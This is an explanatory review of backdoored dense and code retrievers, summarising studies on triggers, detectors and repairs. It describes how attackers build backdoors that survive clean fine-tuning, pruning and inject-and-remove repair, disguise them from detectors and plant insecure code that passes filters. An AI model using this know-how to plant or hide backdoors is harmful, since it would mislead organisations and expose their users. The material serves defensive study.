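# Backdoors built to survive scanning and repair of retrieval models

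## How a retriever can carry a backdoor, and what scans and repairs assume

A dense retriever is a model that turns queries and documents into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Search engines use dense retrievers, as do retrieval-augmented generation systems, in which a language model writes its answer from retrieved passages. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a pattern or some other property of the input. On all other inputs, a backdoored retriever returns sensible documents, so ordinary testing gives users no reason to suspect it.

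Training a retriever is expensive, so many organisations download a checkpoint (a saved set of model weights) instead. They can scan it for backdoors or attempt a repair, which is any change to the weights meant to remove a backdoor (papers also call this purification or mitigation). Researchers developed most of these scans and repairs on image classifiers, and each one assumes something about what a backdoor does inside a network. An attacker who knows the assumption can build a backdoor that violates it, which is called an adaptive attack. How far organisations can trust a downloaded model after a clean scan or a repair depends on how well these assumptions hold.

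### How a dense retriever ranks documents

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, set out the design that much later work follows. They split the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each and trained two encoders, one for questions and one for passages. An encoder is the neural network that turns an input into a vector, and that vector is the input's embedding, here a list of 768 numbers. The passage encoder runs once over the whole collection, and an index stores the results. When a question arrives, only the question encoder has to run. The system then fetches the k passages with the highest similarity to the question, where k is usually between 20 and 100. Similarity is the dot product of the two embeddings:

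sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Unlike keyword search, dense retrieval can match different words with similar meanings. A question about the "bad guy" in a film can find a passage that only mentions a "villain". On a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever found an answer among the top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, the standard keyword method.

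The encoders learn this geometry by contrastive training. Each training example pairs a question with a relevant passage and sets it against several irrelevant ones. If s⁺ is the score of the relevant passage and each s⁻ the score of an irrelevant one, training lowers the quantity

−log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ]

which shrinks as the relevant passage pulls ahead of the rest. The irrelevant passages come cheaply: in a batch of 128 questions, each question treats the other 127 questions' passages as wrong answers. Nothing in the formula rewards a high score as such. Add the same number to every score and the fraction stays exactly as it was.

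The same is true when the trained retriever ranks documents, and this limits what a backdoor can do. The following example uses the query "Who wrote Middlemarch?", a collection of three documents, and invented scores.

| Document | Plain query | Every score raised by 0.10 | Query with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography of George Eliot | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| History of Coventry | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
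| Guide to an Italian cathedral | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

Raising every score by 0.10 leaves the biography first and the cathedral guide last. The order changes in the last column, so a system that returns one document now returns the guide. A system that returns two gives the guide and the biography, so a reader can still find the answer. To hide the biography from that system, the attacker must get both other documents to rank above it. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, a study of backdoored retrievers, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) make the general point that a uniform offset cannot change the retrieved set, so a trigger has to move documents across the top-k cutoff. They also distinguish a changed ranking from actual harm, since a language model may ignore an irrelevant passage or answer from what it learned in training.

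The index already holds the document embeddings when a query arrives, so a trigger in the query can change only the query's own embedding, say from u to u′. The score of a document with embedding v then changes by (u′ − u) · v, which raises the scores of documents that lie in the direction of the shift and lowers the scores of those that lie the other way. A trigger must therefore shift the query embedding to change the scores. Detectors can look for this shift, though it need not be larger than the difference between two ordinary phrasings of a question.

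### What the attacker controls

In the setting that Xu and colleagues study, the victim obtains a retriever checkpoint from a public repository or an outside trainer, indexes a trusted collection with it and runs everything locally. The attacker had full control of the weights before publication but has no access to anything afterwards. The documents, the language model, its instructions and the rest of the software are all genuine. The attacker wants the retriever to work well on clean questions and to do one of three things on triggered ones: rank the supporting evidence low, keep one chosen document in the results, or return passages that make the language model keep searching at the victim's expense. The last goal makes sense because the victim runs agentic search, in which a language model issues a series of queries before it answers. Each query includes the user's original question,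 so a trigger in the question reaches the retriever every time.

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, describe the same supply chain for image encoders and distinguish two possible attackers: the provider who trained the encoder, and a third party who takes a clean encoder from a reputable provider, adds a backdoor and republishes it. In the second case, the original provider's reputation is no evidence that the copy is clean.

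Many attacks on retrieval need both a compromised model and a document that the attacker has planted in the victim's collection. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) backdoored a retriever so that queries with grammatical mistakes return the attacker's passages, which must be in the index. They needed to plant only 0.048% of the corpus, but that is roughly 10,000 passages in their Wikipedia collection of 21 million. A company that indexes its own manuals, or a library of published papers, can make planting very hard. The attack by Xu and colleagues needs no planted documents, because the attacker can read a copy of the collection and picks a target from the documents already there. Controlling what enters the index therefore helps against the attack of Long and colleagues but not against a retriever that misranks genuine documents, where defence depends entirely on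 examining the model.

### Verdicts on models and scores for inputs

The term "backdoor detector" covers two kinds of tool. A model scanner checks a whole checkpoint, ideally before anyone deploys it. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, aims to determine in this way whether a given network contains a backdoor. An input filter, such as *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), scores single inputs for signs of a trigger while the model is in use. A filter may catch triggered queries reliably and still not help someone decide whether to trust a newly downloaded model, because no triggered query has arrived yet.

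Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's result. For a classifier, that result is the attacker's chosen label. Jia and colleagues put a backdoor into an image encoder that Google had trained and released, then built a traffic-sign classifier on top of it. The classifier assigned the attacker's label to 98.93% of triggered images. Its accuracy on clean images was 78.42%, slightly above the 76.53% of a classifier built on the untouched encoder, so someone choosing between them by accuracy would, if anything, have picked the backdoored one. For a retriever, success could mean that a triggered query returns a chosen document or that it loses the correct one. The rates of these two outcomes can differ widely, as the two-document version of the toy example shows.

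The usual measure for a filter is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random triggered input above a random clean one. Suppose two triggered queries score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The triggered query scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. A value far below 50% means that the scores still separate the two groups, but triggered inputs tend to score lower. A researcher who knows which queries carry the trigger can reverse the scores, but the owner of a suspect checkpoint doesn't have that information. AUROC also doesn't determine the threshold at which a filter should raise an alarm.

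### Three families of detector

The oldest family analyses embeddings or other internal activations of a network. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, rely on the idea that a network can give a poisoned training example and a genuine one the same label for different reasons. It may label a stop sign as a speed limit because of a sticker on it, and a real speed limit sign because of the sign's own features. The researchers run all the training data through the network, record the activations of the last hidden layer, group them by label, reduce their dimensions and use k-means to split each group into two clusters. K-means returns two clusters even when the data is clean, so a further test has to determine whether the split indicates poisoning. One test compares the clusters' sizes, because clean data tends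 to split roughly in half and poisoned data into a large and a small group. Another measures how well two clusters fit the data. In their experiments, more than 99% of the poisoned examples fell into a different cluster from the legitimate ones.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) also use representations to find corrupted training examples. For each label, they subtract the average representation from each example's, find the direction along which the results vary most, and score each example by its squared projection on that direction. They then discard the highest-scoring examples and retrain. When 250 of the 5,000 images under a label were corrupted, a network could learn to misclassify over 90% of test images containing the trigger. Removal and retraining often brought that rate to within 1% of a clean network's.

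Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method must work. If a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned and neither the poisoned nor the clean group has variance above σ² in any direction, the method can separate the groups whenever the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. That distance is about eleven standard deviations at ε = 5% and about twenty-four at 1%. They say the constants are loose, but the rarer the poisoned examples, the farther apart the averages must be for the guarantee to apply. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel, can leave poisoned and clean vectors poorly separated for a clustering method. Tran and colleagues also used single-pixel triggers, so the choice of statistic evidently matters a good deal.

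Both methods were developed for a less severe threat, in which the attacker tampers with the training data but the user trains the network and can still inspect that data. Here, the user downloads a checkpoint and has neither the data nor any control over the training.

Trigger inversion, the second family, needs no training data. It uses optimization to search for an input change that makes a model behave as if a trigger were present. Wang and colleagues reason that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a clean network classify arbitrary images as "cat" takes a large alteration, but if a backdoor lets a small sticker do this, an alteration no larger than the sticker is enough. For each label, their method computes the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to all other images, then compares the patch sizes. If nine of ten labels need patches of around 100 pixels and the tenth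 needs 12, the tenth is the likely target and its patch approximates the trigger. The defender needs the model, some correctly labelled clean samples and a fair amount of computation. The comparison also requires that most labels be free of backdoors and that the trigger be small.

Filters in the third family disturb the input and check how the output changes. In an example with handwritten digits, Gao and colleagues blend an image of an 8 with randomly drawn images of other digits, and the network's predictions vary. When they stamp the same 8 with a trigger whose target is 7 and repeat the blends, the network predicts 7 every time. Entropy, −Σ p log p over the predicted classes, measures this variation. It is zero when every blend gets the same prediction and grows as the predictions spread out, so low entropy marks a suspect input. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, the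 filter let through fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall, and on two of the three image datasets it made no errors of either kind. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a search service that receives 100,000 clean queries a day would still wrongly flag 1,000 of them.

The filter needs only the model's outputs, which lets *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extend it beyond images. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) adapt the idea to text. They construct a word-based perturbation and detect triggered sentences by their classifications, which tend to be much more stable under it than those of clean sentences. They tested the method on two classification tasks, sentiment analysis and toxic language detection.

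### Why class labels matter

All of these methods depend on class labels, which a retriever does not have. Activation clustering and spectral signatures examine one label at a time, which removes most of the legitimate variety before they look for anomalies. If a scan instead pools all of a search system's queries, the strongest direction in their embeddings may well separate questions about sport from questions about medicine, and a small group of triggered queries has to stand out against that difference.

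Trigger inversion runs a separate optimization for each label a backdoor might target. This is practical for a digit classifier with ten possible targets, but not for a retriever over Wikipedia with 21 million. A backdoor that only lowers the right document's rank may have no fixed target to find. Jia and colleagues had a similar problem with image encoders. Neural Cleanse is designed for classifiers, so they could not run it on the encoder and instead ran it on classifiers built from the encoder. It flagged none of the three backdoored classifiers, whose anomaly indexes of 1.94, 1.34 and 1.25 were below its threshold of 2.

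Disturbing the input carries over to retrievers more easily, since a tester can alter a query and see which documents come back. But it is less clear how a clean retriever should respond. Two blended digits should confuse a classifier, and nobody has an equally firm expectation of what a retriever should return for half of one question joined to half of another. A backdoor that promotes a single document would keep returning it as the query changes, which is the sign these detectors look for, but one that scatters irrelevant passages might not show that sign. Xu and colleagues had to replace class entropy with the entropy of returned documents, and they also reworked the other detectors to run without labels. A poor result from an adapted detector may reflect the adaptation rather than the original idea.

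### Three assumptions

Scanning and repair methods rely on three assumptions about backdoors, which attacks on text retrievers, code-search models and image networks have since tested.

Pruning repairs a model by deleting or zeroing chosen neurons or weights. It assumes that a backdoor sits in few neurons. An early method, Fine-Pruning, removes neurons that stay dormant on clean data, on the theory that these neurons respond to the trigger, and then trains the network further. If the backdoor uses neurons that the model also needs for ordinary inputs, pruning cannot remove it without harming the model's ordinary performance. Wang and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning quickly degraded one of their models, a traffic-sign classifier.

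**Some scans assume that a backdoor leaves a visible mark in the embeddings.** Tran and colleagues give a reason to expect one: the trigger alone predicts the label, so training amplifies its signal until triggered examples stand apart. They regard this as a barrier for attackers, because an undetectable attack would have to prevent such traces. That is true for an attacker who can only add examples to someone else's training set, but the publisher of a checkpoint runs the training and can shape the embeddings along with the behaviour. The trigger must still move the query's embedding to change the ranking, but whether that movement stands out from the normal spread of queries is an open question.

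Clean fine-tuning is further training on data that contains no poisoned examples, and as a repair it assumes that this training will overwrite the associations behind a backdoor. It is the easiest repair to try, and many users do it anyway to adapt a model to their own field. But clean data never contains the trigger, so no example corrects the backdoor's output, and a retriever that already ranks clean queries well receives only small corrections. Any loss of the backdoor is a side effect, and its extent depends on how far the training moves the weights the trigger relies on.

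## A text retriever tested against seven detectors and three repairs

In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu and colleagues trained backdoors into two public text retrievers, tried three kinds of repair, and measured how well seven detectors could tell triggered queries from clean ones. None of the repairs worked. Most of the detectors, adapted for retrieval, did well at first but much worse after the researchers disguised the backdoor.

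### The search system and the harm

The retrievers, E5 and Contriever, searched a Wikipedia collection for a search agent, a language model with about seven billion parameters. A trigger in the user's question reaches the retriever in every search round, but the attacker can't control the words the agent adds. The researchers used the same agent and collection for clean and backdoored retrievers, so differences in the answers came from the retrievers' weights.

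They took 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, while TriviaQA consists of trivia questions. F1, the main score, measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. If P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

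F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the reference "World's Best Goalkeeper", the answer "Best Goalkeeper" has P = 1 and R = 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the researchers' percentage scale. They average the F1 scores over all questions.

Xu and colleagues' main backdoor suppresses evidence by pushing the supporting documents down the ranking, without promoting any single document. With E5 on HotpotQA, F1 was 55.5 for the original retriever, 54.0 for the backdoored one on clean questions, and 25.6 for the backdoored one on questions containing the trigger. They tried three triggers with both retrievers and both datasets. Across these twelve combinations, the trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points, with larger losses on HotpotQA. On clean questions, the backdoored retriever stayed within two points of the original and scored slightly higher in six of the twelve.

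One of the triggers was the ordinary word "author". The researchers collected 90 unmodified questions containing it, and F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retrievers than with the original ones. An attacker who picks such a word doesn't need access to users' questions, because people who ask about books will type it themselves.

Another backdoor promotes a single document, an article on Pavia Cathedral that was already in the collection. On triggered questions, the article ranked first in more than 99.7% of search rounds, and F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points. In one example, the system correctly named the US president's helicopter as "Marine One" on the clean question but answered "Leonardo da Vinci", a name mentioned in the cathedral article, on the triggered one. The agent also searched for about one more round on average on triggered questions, but this did not prevent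 the drop in F1.

The original retrievers never returned the cathedral article for the test questions, but those with this single-document backdoor returned it for 1.8% to 2.7% of clean questions. This may be because the agent's own queries sometimes contained the trigger word.

The researchers also built a backdoor that prolongs searches. In its strongest form, it raised the number of search rounds on triggered questions by 78% to 88% and the time to an answer by 80% to 126%, while F1 fell by 24 to 29 points. They did not test this backdoor against detectors or repairs.

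### Three repairs

To test the repairs, Xu and colleagues used E5 retrievers with the "author" trigger and gave the defender 27,500 clean training pairs. They built a new index after each repair, because changing the weights can alter document embeddings as well as query embeddings. They asked 1,000 questions per dataset, with and without the trigger.

Clean fine-tuning ran for 5 to 30 passes through the clean pairs. For pruning, the researchers zeroed the 30% of weights closest to zero in the network's linear layers, held them at zero, and fine-tuned the model on the same schedule.

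In inject-and-remove repair, the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger in the suspect model, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also erases the unknown backdoor. Xu and colleagues adapted the procedure from BPO, a 2026 method by Huang and colleagues for image tasks. They tried two versions. In the one-document version, the defender's trigger leads every query to the same document. In the scattered version, it leads each query to a document that belongs to another query. The defender then trains the retriever to return the correct documents even when the trigger is present, with a penalty on large weights.

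| Retriever | HotpotQA F1, clean | HotpotQA F1, triggered | TriviaQA F1, clean | TriviaQA F1, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-suppressing backdoor, no repair | 53.99 | 25.62 | 72.35 | 46.71 |
| After clean fine-tuning | 55.51 | 25.46 | 70.62 | 47.50 |
| After pruning and fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 | 71.74 | 47.64 |
| Single-document backdoor, no repair | 57.04 | 28.07 | 71.15 | 48.67 |
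| After inject-and-remove, scattered | 53.64 | 27.54 | 70.64 | 47.72 |
| After inject-and-remove, one document | 55.96 | 25.99 | 70.99 | 47.97 |

For each repair and dataset, the researchers selected the checkpoint with the highest triggered F1. This favours the repair, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not select checkpoints this way. Even so, no repair raised triggered F1 on HotpotQA, and the best gain on TriviaQA was less than one point. Longer fine-tuning did not consistently help.

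The failure of clean fine-tuning is slightly worse than it looks, because the clean data may have included direct corrections of the backdoor. Clean data normally contains no trigger, but the trigger here, "author", is a common word that appears in 0.8% of TriviaQA's questions. If the rate is the same in the 27,500 clean pairs, about 220 of them matched a triggered question with the right document, unless the researchers filtered those pairs out.

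The pruning result is weaker evidence because the pruning removed weights close to zero, which contribute little to any of the model's behaviour, including the backdoor. Xu and colleagues did not try choosing which neurons to prune by their activation. That would be a stronger test of whether a backdoor is concentrated in a few places.

The table also doesn't show which of the three repairs works best, because they were not tested on the same backdoor. The starting figures for fine-tuning and pruning match the evidence-suppressing backdoor, while those for inject-and-remove match the one that promotes Pavia Cathedral.

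### When the defender's own backdoor disappears

To check the repair's progress in the one-document version of inject-and-remove, Xu and colleagues measured how often the defender's document won on 512 training pairs when the query carried the defender's trigger. The rate rose to 100% after planting and dropped to 0% after removal. Although the repair fully succeeded by this measure, the original trigger still lowered F1 on HotpotQA from 55.96 to 25.99, a gap of 30 points, compared with 29 before the repair.

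In practice, a defender would see only the first of those results, because they can test the trigger they planted but not one they don't know. A report that "the backdoor success rate fell from 100% to 0%" could be accurate for the planted backdoor and still not cover the unknown one.

The method has a better record in generative language models. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, studied backdoors that make such a model comply with harmful requests. Their triggers were inserted words, literary styles and sentence structures. To find out whether different backdoors work alike inside the model, they measured the average change that a trigger causes in each layer's activations. If h(x) is a layer's activation for prompt x, and x + t is the same prompt with trigger t, the change is

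c(t) = average over prompts of [h(x + t) − h(x)]

They compared these changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds. The researchers suspect that the backdoors share a mechanism, because each has to switch the model from refusing to complying. If so, training the model to refuse despite a known trigger could also disable the switch for an unknown one.

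The repair results fit this idea. Repair cut the success rate of a hidden inserted-string backdoor in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 84% to 1%. Across three models and three kinds of trigger, repairing an already backdoored model left success rates between 0% and 7%. Fine-tuning the Llama model on refusals alone left rates of 24% to 88%, so the planted backdoor evidently had an effect that ordinary fine-tuning did not. General answer quality held up in two of the models and fell somewhat in the third. Each rate comes from 99 prompts and a single run.

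*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, introduces a related method called Locphylax. The method plants two known backdoors and adds a training term that draws the internal representations of their triggers together. In the experiments, inputs with the hidden trigger moved towards the same region in the model's last layer and began to produce the planted response. Further training then replaced that response with correct answers. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% after repair. In its sentiment classification comparison, the average over three language models was about 97% before any repair and about 74% after clean fine-tuning.

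The two groups disagree about what the defender must know. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's goal but not the trigger. When they planted a backdoor that makes a model insult the user, removing it barely affected a hidden backdoor for harmful requests. Lin and colleagues say their defender needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. In their case study, the hidden and planted backdoors produced different phrases, but all of them inserted set phrases into answers on the same sentiment task. These behaviours differ much less than insults and harmful instructions do, so the results may be compatible.

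Neither group tested a backdoor built to resist inject-and-remove repair. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to make the hidden trigger's internal changes unlike those of the planted one. Lin and colleagues tried 26 examples in which the model begins with a refusal before giving the harmful answer, and their repair still worked. That variation changes where the harmful text appears but does not test the repair's main assumption.

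A retriever may break that assumption without any special effort by the attacker. It has no general switch between refusing and complying. A trigger works by shifting the query's embedding, and a shift towards the defender's chosen document may have little in common with a shift towards Pavia Cathedral. Training that cancels one shift could then leave the other intact. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet compared the shifts as Iwahana and colleagues compared activations.

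A defender could also plant two different backdoors, remove only one and see whether the other survives. If it does, the removal doesn't carry over even between backdoors the defender designed. If both disappear, the defender has learned more about those two than about the attacker's backdoor.

The repair may also have failed because it was poorly tuned. An attacker can run a weak version of such a repair before publishing the model, which can reduce the signals that detectors look for while the original backdoor keeps working. When Xu and colleagues tried one of these shorter runs on the single-document backdoor, triggered F1 on HotpotQA rose from 26.3 to 33.8, with no loss on clean questions, though it was still more than 22 points below the clean score. The much longer defensive runs brought no gain. The two procedures also penalise large weights differently, so length may not be the cause,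 but a better-tuned repair could probably recover more than the table suggests. Xu and colleagues leave an effective version for retrievers to future work.

### Seven detectors without class labels

All seven detectors, including those originally designed to scan models, score individual queries. The main comparison used 1,000 unmodified questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions. Thirty contained "author", and the detectors had no information about which ones. The researchers used a separate set of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, eight of them triggered, to choose how strongly to disguise the backdoor. For detectors that need fitting, they drew 128 questions at random, fitted the detector to them without labels, and scored the other 872. They repeated this 200 times.

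Xu and colleagues apply activation clustering to the whole pool of queries instead of one class label at a time. They reduce each query embedding to at most 50 dimensions, split the queries into two clusters, and treat the smaller cluster as suspicious. A query's score is its distance from the larger cluster's centre minus its distance from the smaller cluster's centre, so queries closer to the smaller cluster's centre score higher. They also compute the original spectral signatures score over the whole pool.

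Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO, a 2022 scanner for language models, both use trigger inversion. For retrieval, the researchers replaced both with a single procedure that searches for an artificial word vector. When placed in front of a question, the vector should move the suspect retriever's embedding a long way but a clean reference retriever's embedding as little as possible. The procedure then scores each question by how closely any of its words resembles that vector. It omits the comparison across labels that Neural Cleanse uses to reach a verdict on a model. The two entries are separate runs of this same procedure, so the study contains six detection methods, not seven. The need for a clean reference also limits the procedure's use, because an organisation that already has a clean version of the same retriever could often just deploy it.

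The other three detectors alter the query. TopK instability inserts eight common words, one at a time, and compares the returned documents with the original results using the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of shared documents divided by the number of distinct documents. If the original query returns documents A, B and C, and the altered one returns A, B and D, they share two of the four distinct documents, so the distance is 0.5. This detector needs only the retriever's output.

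The adapted version of RAP inserts the same eight words but measures how far the query's embedding moves. It omits the original method's step of training a special perturbation. For STRIP, the researchers join the first half of a question to the second halves of eight others, pool the retrieved documents, and calculate the entropy of that pool. In both RAP and STRIP, a query scores high if its result is far from the median in either direction, since nobody knows in advance whether a trigger will make retrieval more or less stable. For the tests based on retrieved documents, the researchers searched 50,000 Wikipedia passages plus passages connected to the questions, far fewer than in the full collection.

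### Separation before and after the disguise

The researchers summarise each detector by its separation, the average distance of its AUROC from 50% over N runs:

separation = (1/N) Σ |AUROCᵢ − 50|

Separation ranges from 0, where the scores carry no information about the trigger, to 50, where they divide the two groups perfectly. Two runs with AUROCs of 90% and 10% have an average AUROC of 50%, the same as guessing, but an average separation of 40.

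| Detector | Evidence-suppressing, before | Evidence-suppressing, after | Single-document, before | Single-document, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 41.22 | 23.83 | 35.29 | 30.61 |
| Spectral signatures | 46.53 | 29.26 | 40.39 | 26.22 |
| Neural Cleanse, adapted | 38.23 | 19.40 | 24.98 | 11.96 |
| PICCOLO, adapted | 39.99 | 21.64 | 26.72 | 11.01 |
| TopK instability | 44.63 | 14.66 | 33.95 | 29.26 |
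| RAP, adapted | 11.35 | 10.91 | 6.33 | 8.05 |
| STRIP, adapted | 20.59 | 16.08 | 22.31 | 20.14 |

Before the disguise was added, five of the seven detectors separated the evidence-suppressing backdoor's queries well, and all five lost much of that separation afterwards. The harm barely changed, with triggered F1 on HotpotQA and TriviaQA staying within one point of its earlier value. RAP was weak from the start, so its small change is little evidence of the disguise's effect.

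The backdoor was still far from undetectable, though. A separation of 29 corresponds to an AUROC of 79% if the scores consistently point in the right direction. A triggered query would then score higher than a clean one in about four of every five pairs. Xu and colleagues describe the signals as weakened, which is fair.

Separation can also make a detector look more useful than it is, because it treats an AUROC of 20% as just as good as one of 80%, although a defender can't tell when to reverse the scores. The effect is large for activation clustering on the single-document backdoor. Before the disguise, the mean AUROC was 68% and the separation 35. If every run was equally far from 50%, about a quarter of the runs had an AUROC below 50%. After the disguise, the mean AUROC was 47% and the separation 31, which by the same assumption puts slightly more than half of the runs below 50%. A defender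 who trusted the high scores after the disguise would have done no better than by picking queries at random.

### What an alarm would be worth

When the trigger is rare, most alarms are false, even if the detector rates triggered questions as more suspicious than clean ones on average. At the MuSiQue set's trigger rate of 3%, 10,000 questions would include 300 triggered ones and 9,700 clean ones. The following figures convert AUROC into a number of alarms by assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. They use AUROCs of 96.5% before the disguise and 79.3% after it, which spectral signatures would have if triggered questions were rated as more suspicious on average in every run.

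| AUROC | False-alarm rate on clean questions | Triggered questions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | 5% | 247 of 300 | 485 | 34% |
| 79.3% | 5% | 93 of 300 | 485 | 16% |
| 96.5% | 1% | 179 of 300 | 97 | 65% |
| 79.3% | 1% | 36 of 300 | 97 | 27% |

After the disguise, a filter that wrongly flags 5% of clean questions would miss more than two-thirds of the triggered ones, and five of every six alarms would be false. Still, only 3% of all questions are triggered, so an alarm would make a trigger more likely and might justify a second search with another retriever. Blocking every flagged question would do far more harm than good. If 0.8% of questions were triggered, as in TriviaQA, about 5% of alarms at the same threshold would be correct.

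The measurements are also uncertain. MuSiQue had 30 triggered questions, and each scoring round included about 26 of them. For a sample of that size, the standard error of an AUROC of 79% is about five points by a standard approximation, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 69% and 89%. The 200 repetitions don't reduce this error, because they reuse the same 30 questions. The TriviaQA results are even less reliable because that set has only eight triggered questions. Spectral signatures lost 28 points of separation there, compared with 17 on MuSiQue. Some shrinkage is natural when researchers choose a setting on one small sample and check it on another.

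Xu and colleagues found the single-document backdoor harder to disguise, even though they applied the procedure for longer. This was true for activation clustering and TopK instability, whose separation fell by less than five points each. TopK instability is the more useful of these two detectors. Its AUROC was about 21% after the disguise, because triggered queries kept returning much the same documents when the wording changed. A defender who expects a backdoor to promote one document can reverse the score to look for unusually stable results, which gives an AUROC of 79%. The trigger-inversion detectors, however, ended up with lower separation than on the evidence-suppressing backdoor.

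Counting how often each document appears in search results might work better than the seven detectors, none of which does this. The cathedral article appeared in the top three results for nearly every triggered question, so in a search log with 30 such questions, it would appear for nearly all of them, even on unrelated topics. Counting would not catch a backdoor that returns irrelevant passages from many different documents.

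The tests measured whether triggered queries can be distinguished from clean ones in a retriever already known to contain a backdoor, so none of the scores can establish whether a given checkpoint has one. To judge a downloaded model, a user would need to know how often the same detector raises an alarm on clean retrievers, which Xu and colleagues did not test across separately trained models.

The lack of a comparison with a clean retriever also makes the input scores harder to interpret. Questions that contain "author" tend to be about books, and a clean retriever probably also places them near each other. Some of the original separation of 46.53 for spectral signatures may therefore reflect the subject of the questions. The questions were the same before and after the disguise, so the change to the retriever must have caused the fall to 29.26. But the remaining separation could be a trace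 of the backdoor or roughly what a clean retriever would produce on the same questions.

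## Code-search and edited retrievers: what data filters and benchmark scores miss

An organisation that downloads a retriever will probably start with simpler checks than the seven detectors Xu and colleagues tested, such as filtering suspicious documents out of its collection and running the retriever on a public benchmark. Three groups of researchers have built backdoored retrievers that do well on ordinary questions, and the documents planted in these attacks often get past filters. All three attacks need both a compromised retriever and planted documents, so removing either would stop them.

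### Filters for planted code

In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied systems that search a collection of code for examples before a language model writes a program. Their attack, VenomRACG, makes the retriever rank insecure code highly when a request contains a trigger, which is a common word such as "file". Each planted snippet contains a marker that the retriever associates with the trigger. Filters rely on such markers looking out of place in the surrounding code, but VenomRACG's markers do not.

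The researchers added ten insecure snippets to a collection of 22,176, just under 0.05% of the total. They tested three trigger words, each found in 6% to 8% of requests, and two attackers, one who could read the collection and one who could not. The most successful of the six combinations put at least one planted snippet in the top five results for 51.29% of triggered requests, and the average across all six was 43%.

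In the same combination, GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code for 41.44% of the triggered requests, compared with 17.56% in a system with no attack. With DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 7.56% to 38.71%, but about half of that rise may have a cause other than the planted code. Under BadCode, an earlier attack on code search, 22.62% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable, even though a planted snippet appeared in the model's ten search results for only 0.58% of the same requests.

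The measurement is also noisy, because a language model judged which programs were vulnerable. When Li and colleagues compared the model's judgments with those of human reviewers on 100 programs, the model caught 71.2% of the vulnerable ones but also flagged 22.9% of the safe ones. False alarms at that rate could produce most of a background figure of about 20%.

The researchers tried three filters. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for unusual embeddings, which here come from the backdoored retriever. KillBadCode examines the code itself, using a simple statistical model of which tokens (words and symbols) normally appear together. It flags tokens that don't fit and removes every snippet that contains one. The table gives each filter's recall, the share of planted snippets it caught.

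| Trigger word | Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | BadCode | 82% | 4% | 69% |
| given | VenomRACG | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| file | BadCode | 78% | 4% | 100% |
| file | VenomRACG | 55% | 0% | 70% |
| get | BadCode | 72% | 6% | 100% |
| get | VenomRACG | 75% | 0% | 55% |

KillBadCode caught every BadCode snippet for two of the three words. Its recall of 55% to 70% on VenomRACG was a coincidence, because it flagged ordinary tokens that some of the planted snippets happened to contain. None of those tokens was one of the attack's markers, and it flagged exactly the same tokens in a collection with no planted code.

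Recall doesn't measure this kind of error, because a filter that deleted 65% of the collection at random would also catch about 65% of the planted snippets. To judge a filter, an organisation also needs to know how much clean code it removes, which Li and colleagues do not report for any of the three.

The results for the other two filters are less clear than the researchers suggest. They write that activation clustering caught less of VenomRACG than of the earlier attacks for every trigger word, but it caught slightly more for "get". Spectral signatures missed nearly all of BadCode too, so catching 0% of VenomRACG is weak evidence that the new attack is especially hard to detect. Each VenomRACG figure also averages only two sets of ten snippets, so the difference between 55% and 75% is four snippets.

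BadCode also needed more planted code than VenomRACG to work as well, and the researchers added snippets until the two had similar success rates. They found all the attacks effectively undetectable when each used only ten snippets. VenomRACG's advantage therefore comes partly from needing so little planted code.

A filter that removes seven out of ten planted snippets would weaken the attack but not end it. For the word "file" and an attacker who could read the collection, five planted snippets reached the top five for 31% of triggered requests, and a single one did so for 12%. The retriever would also still have its backdoor, which an attacker could use again by planting another snippet.

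### What happens to benchmark scores

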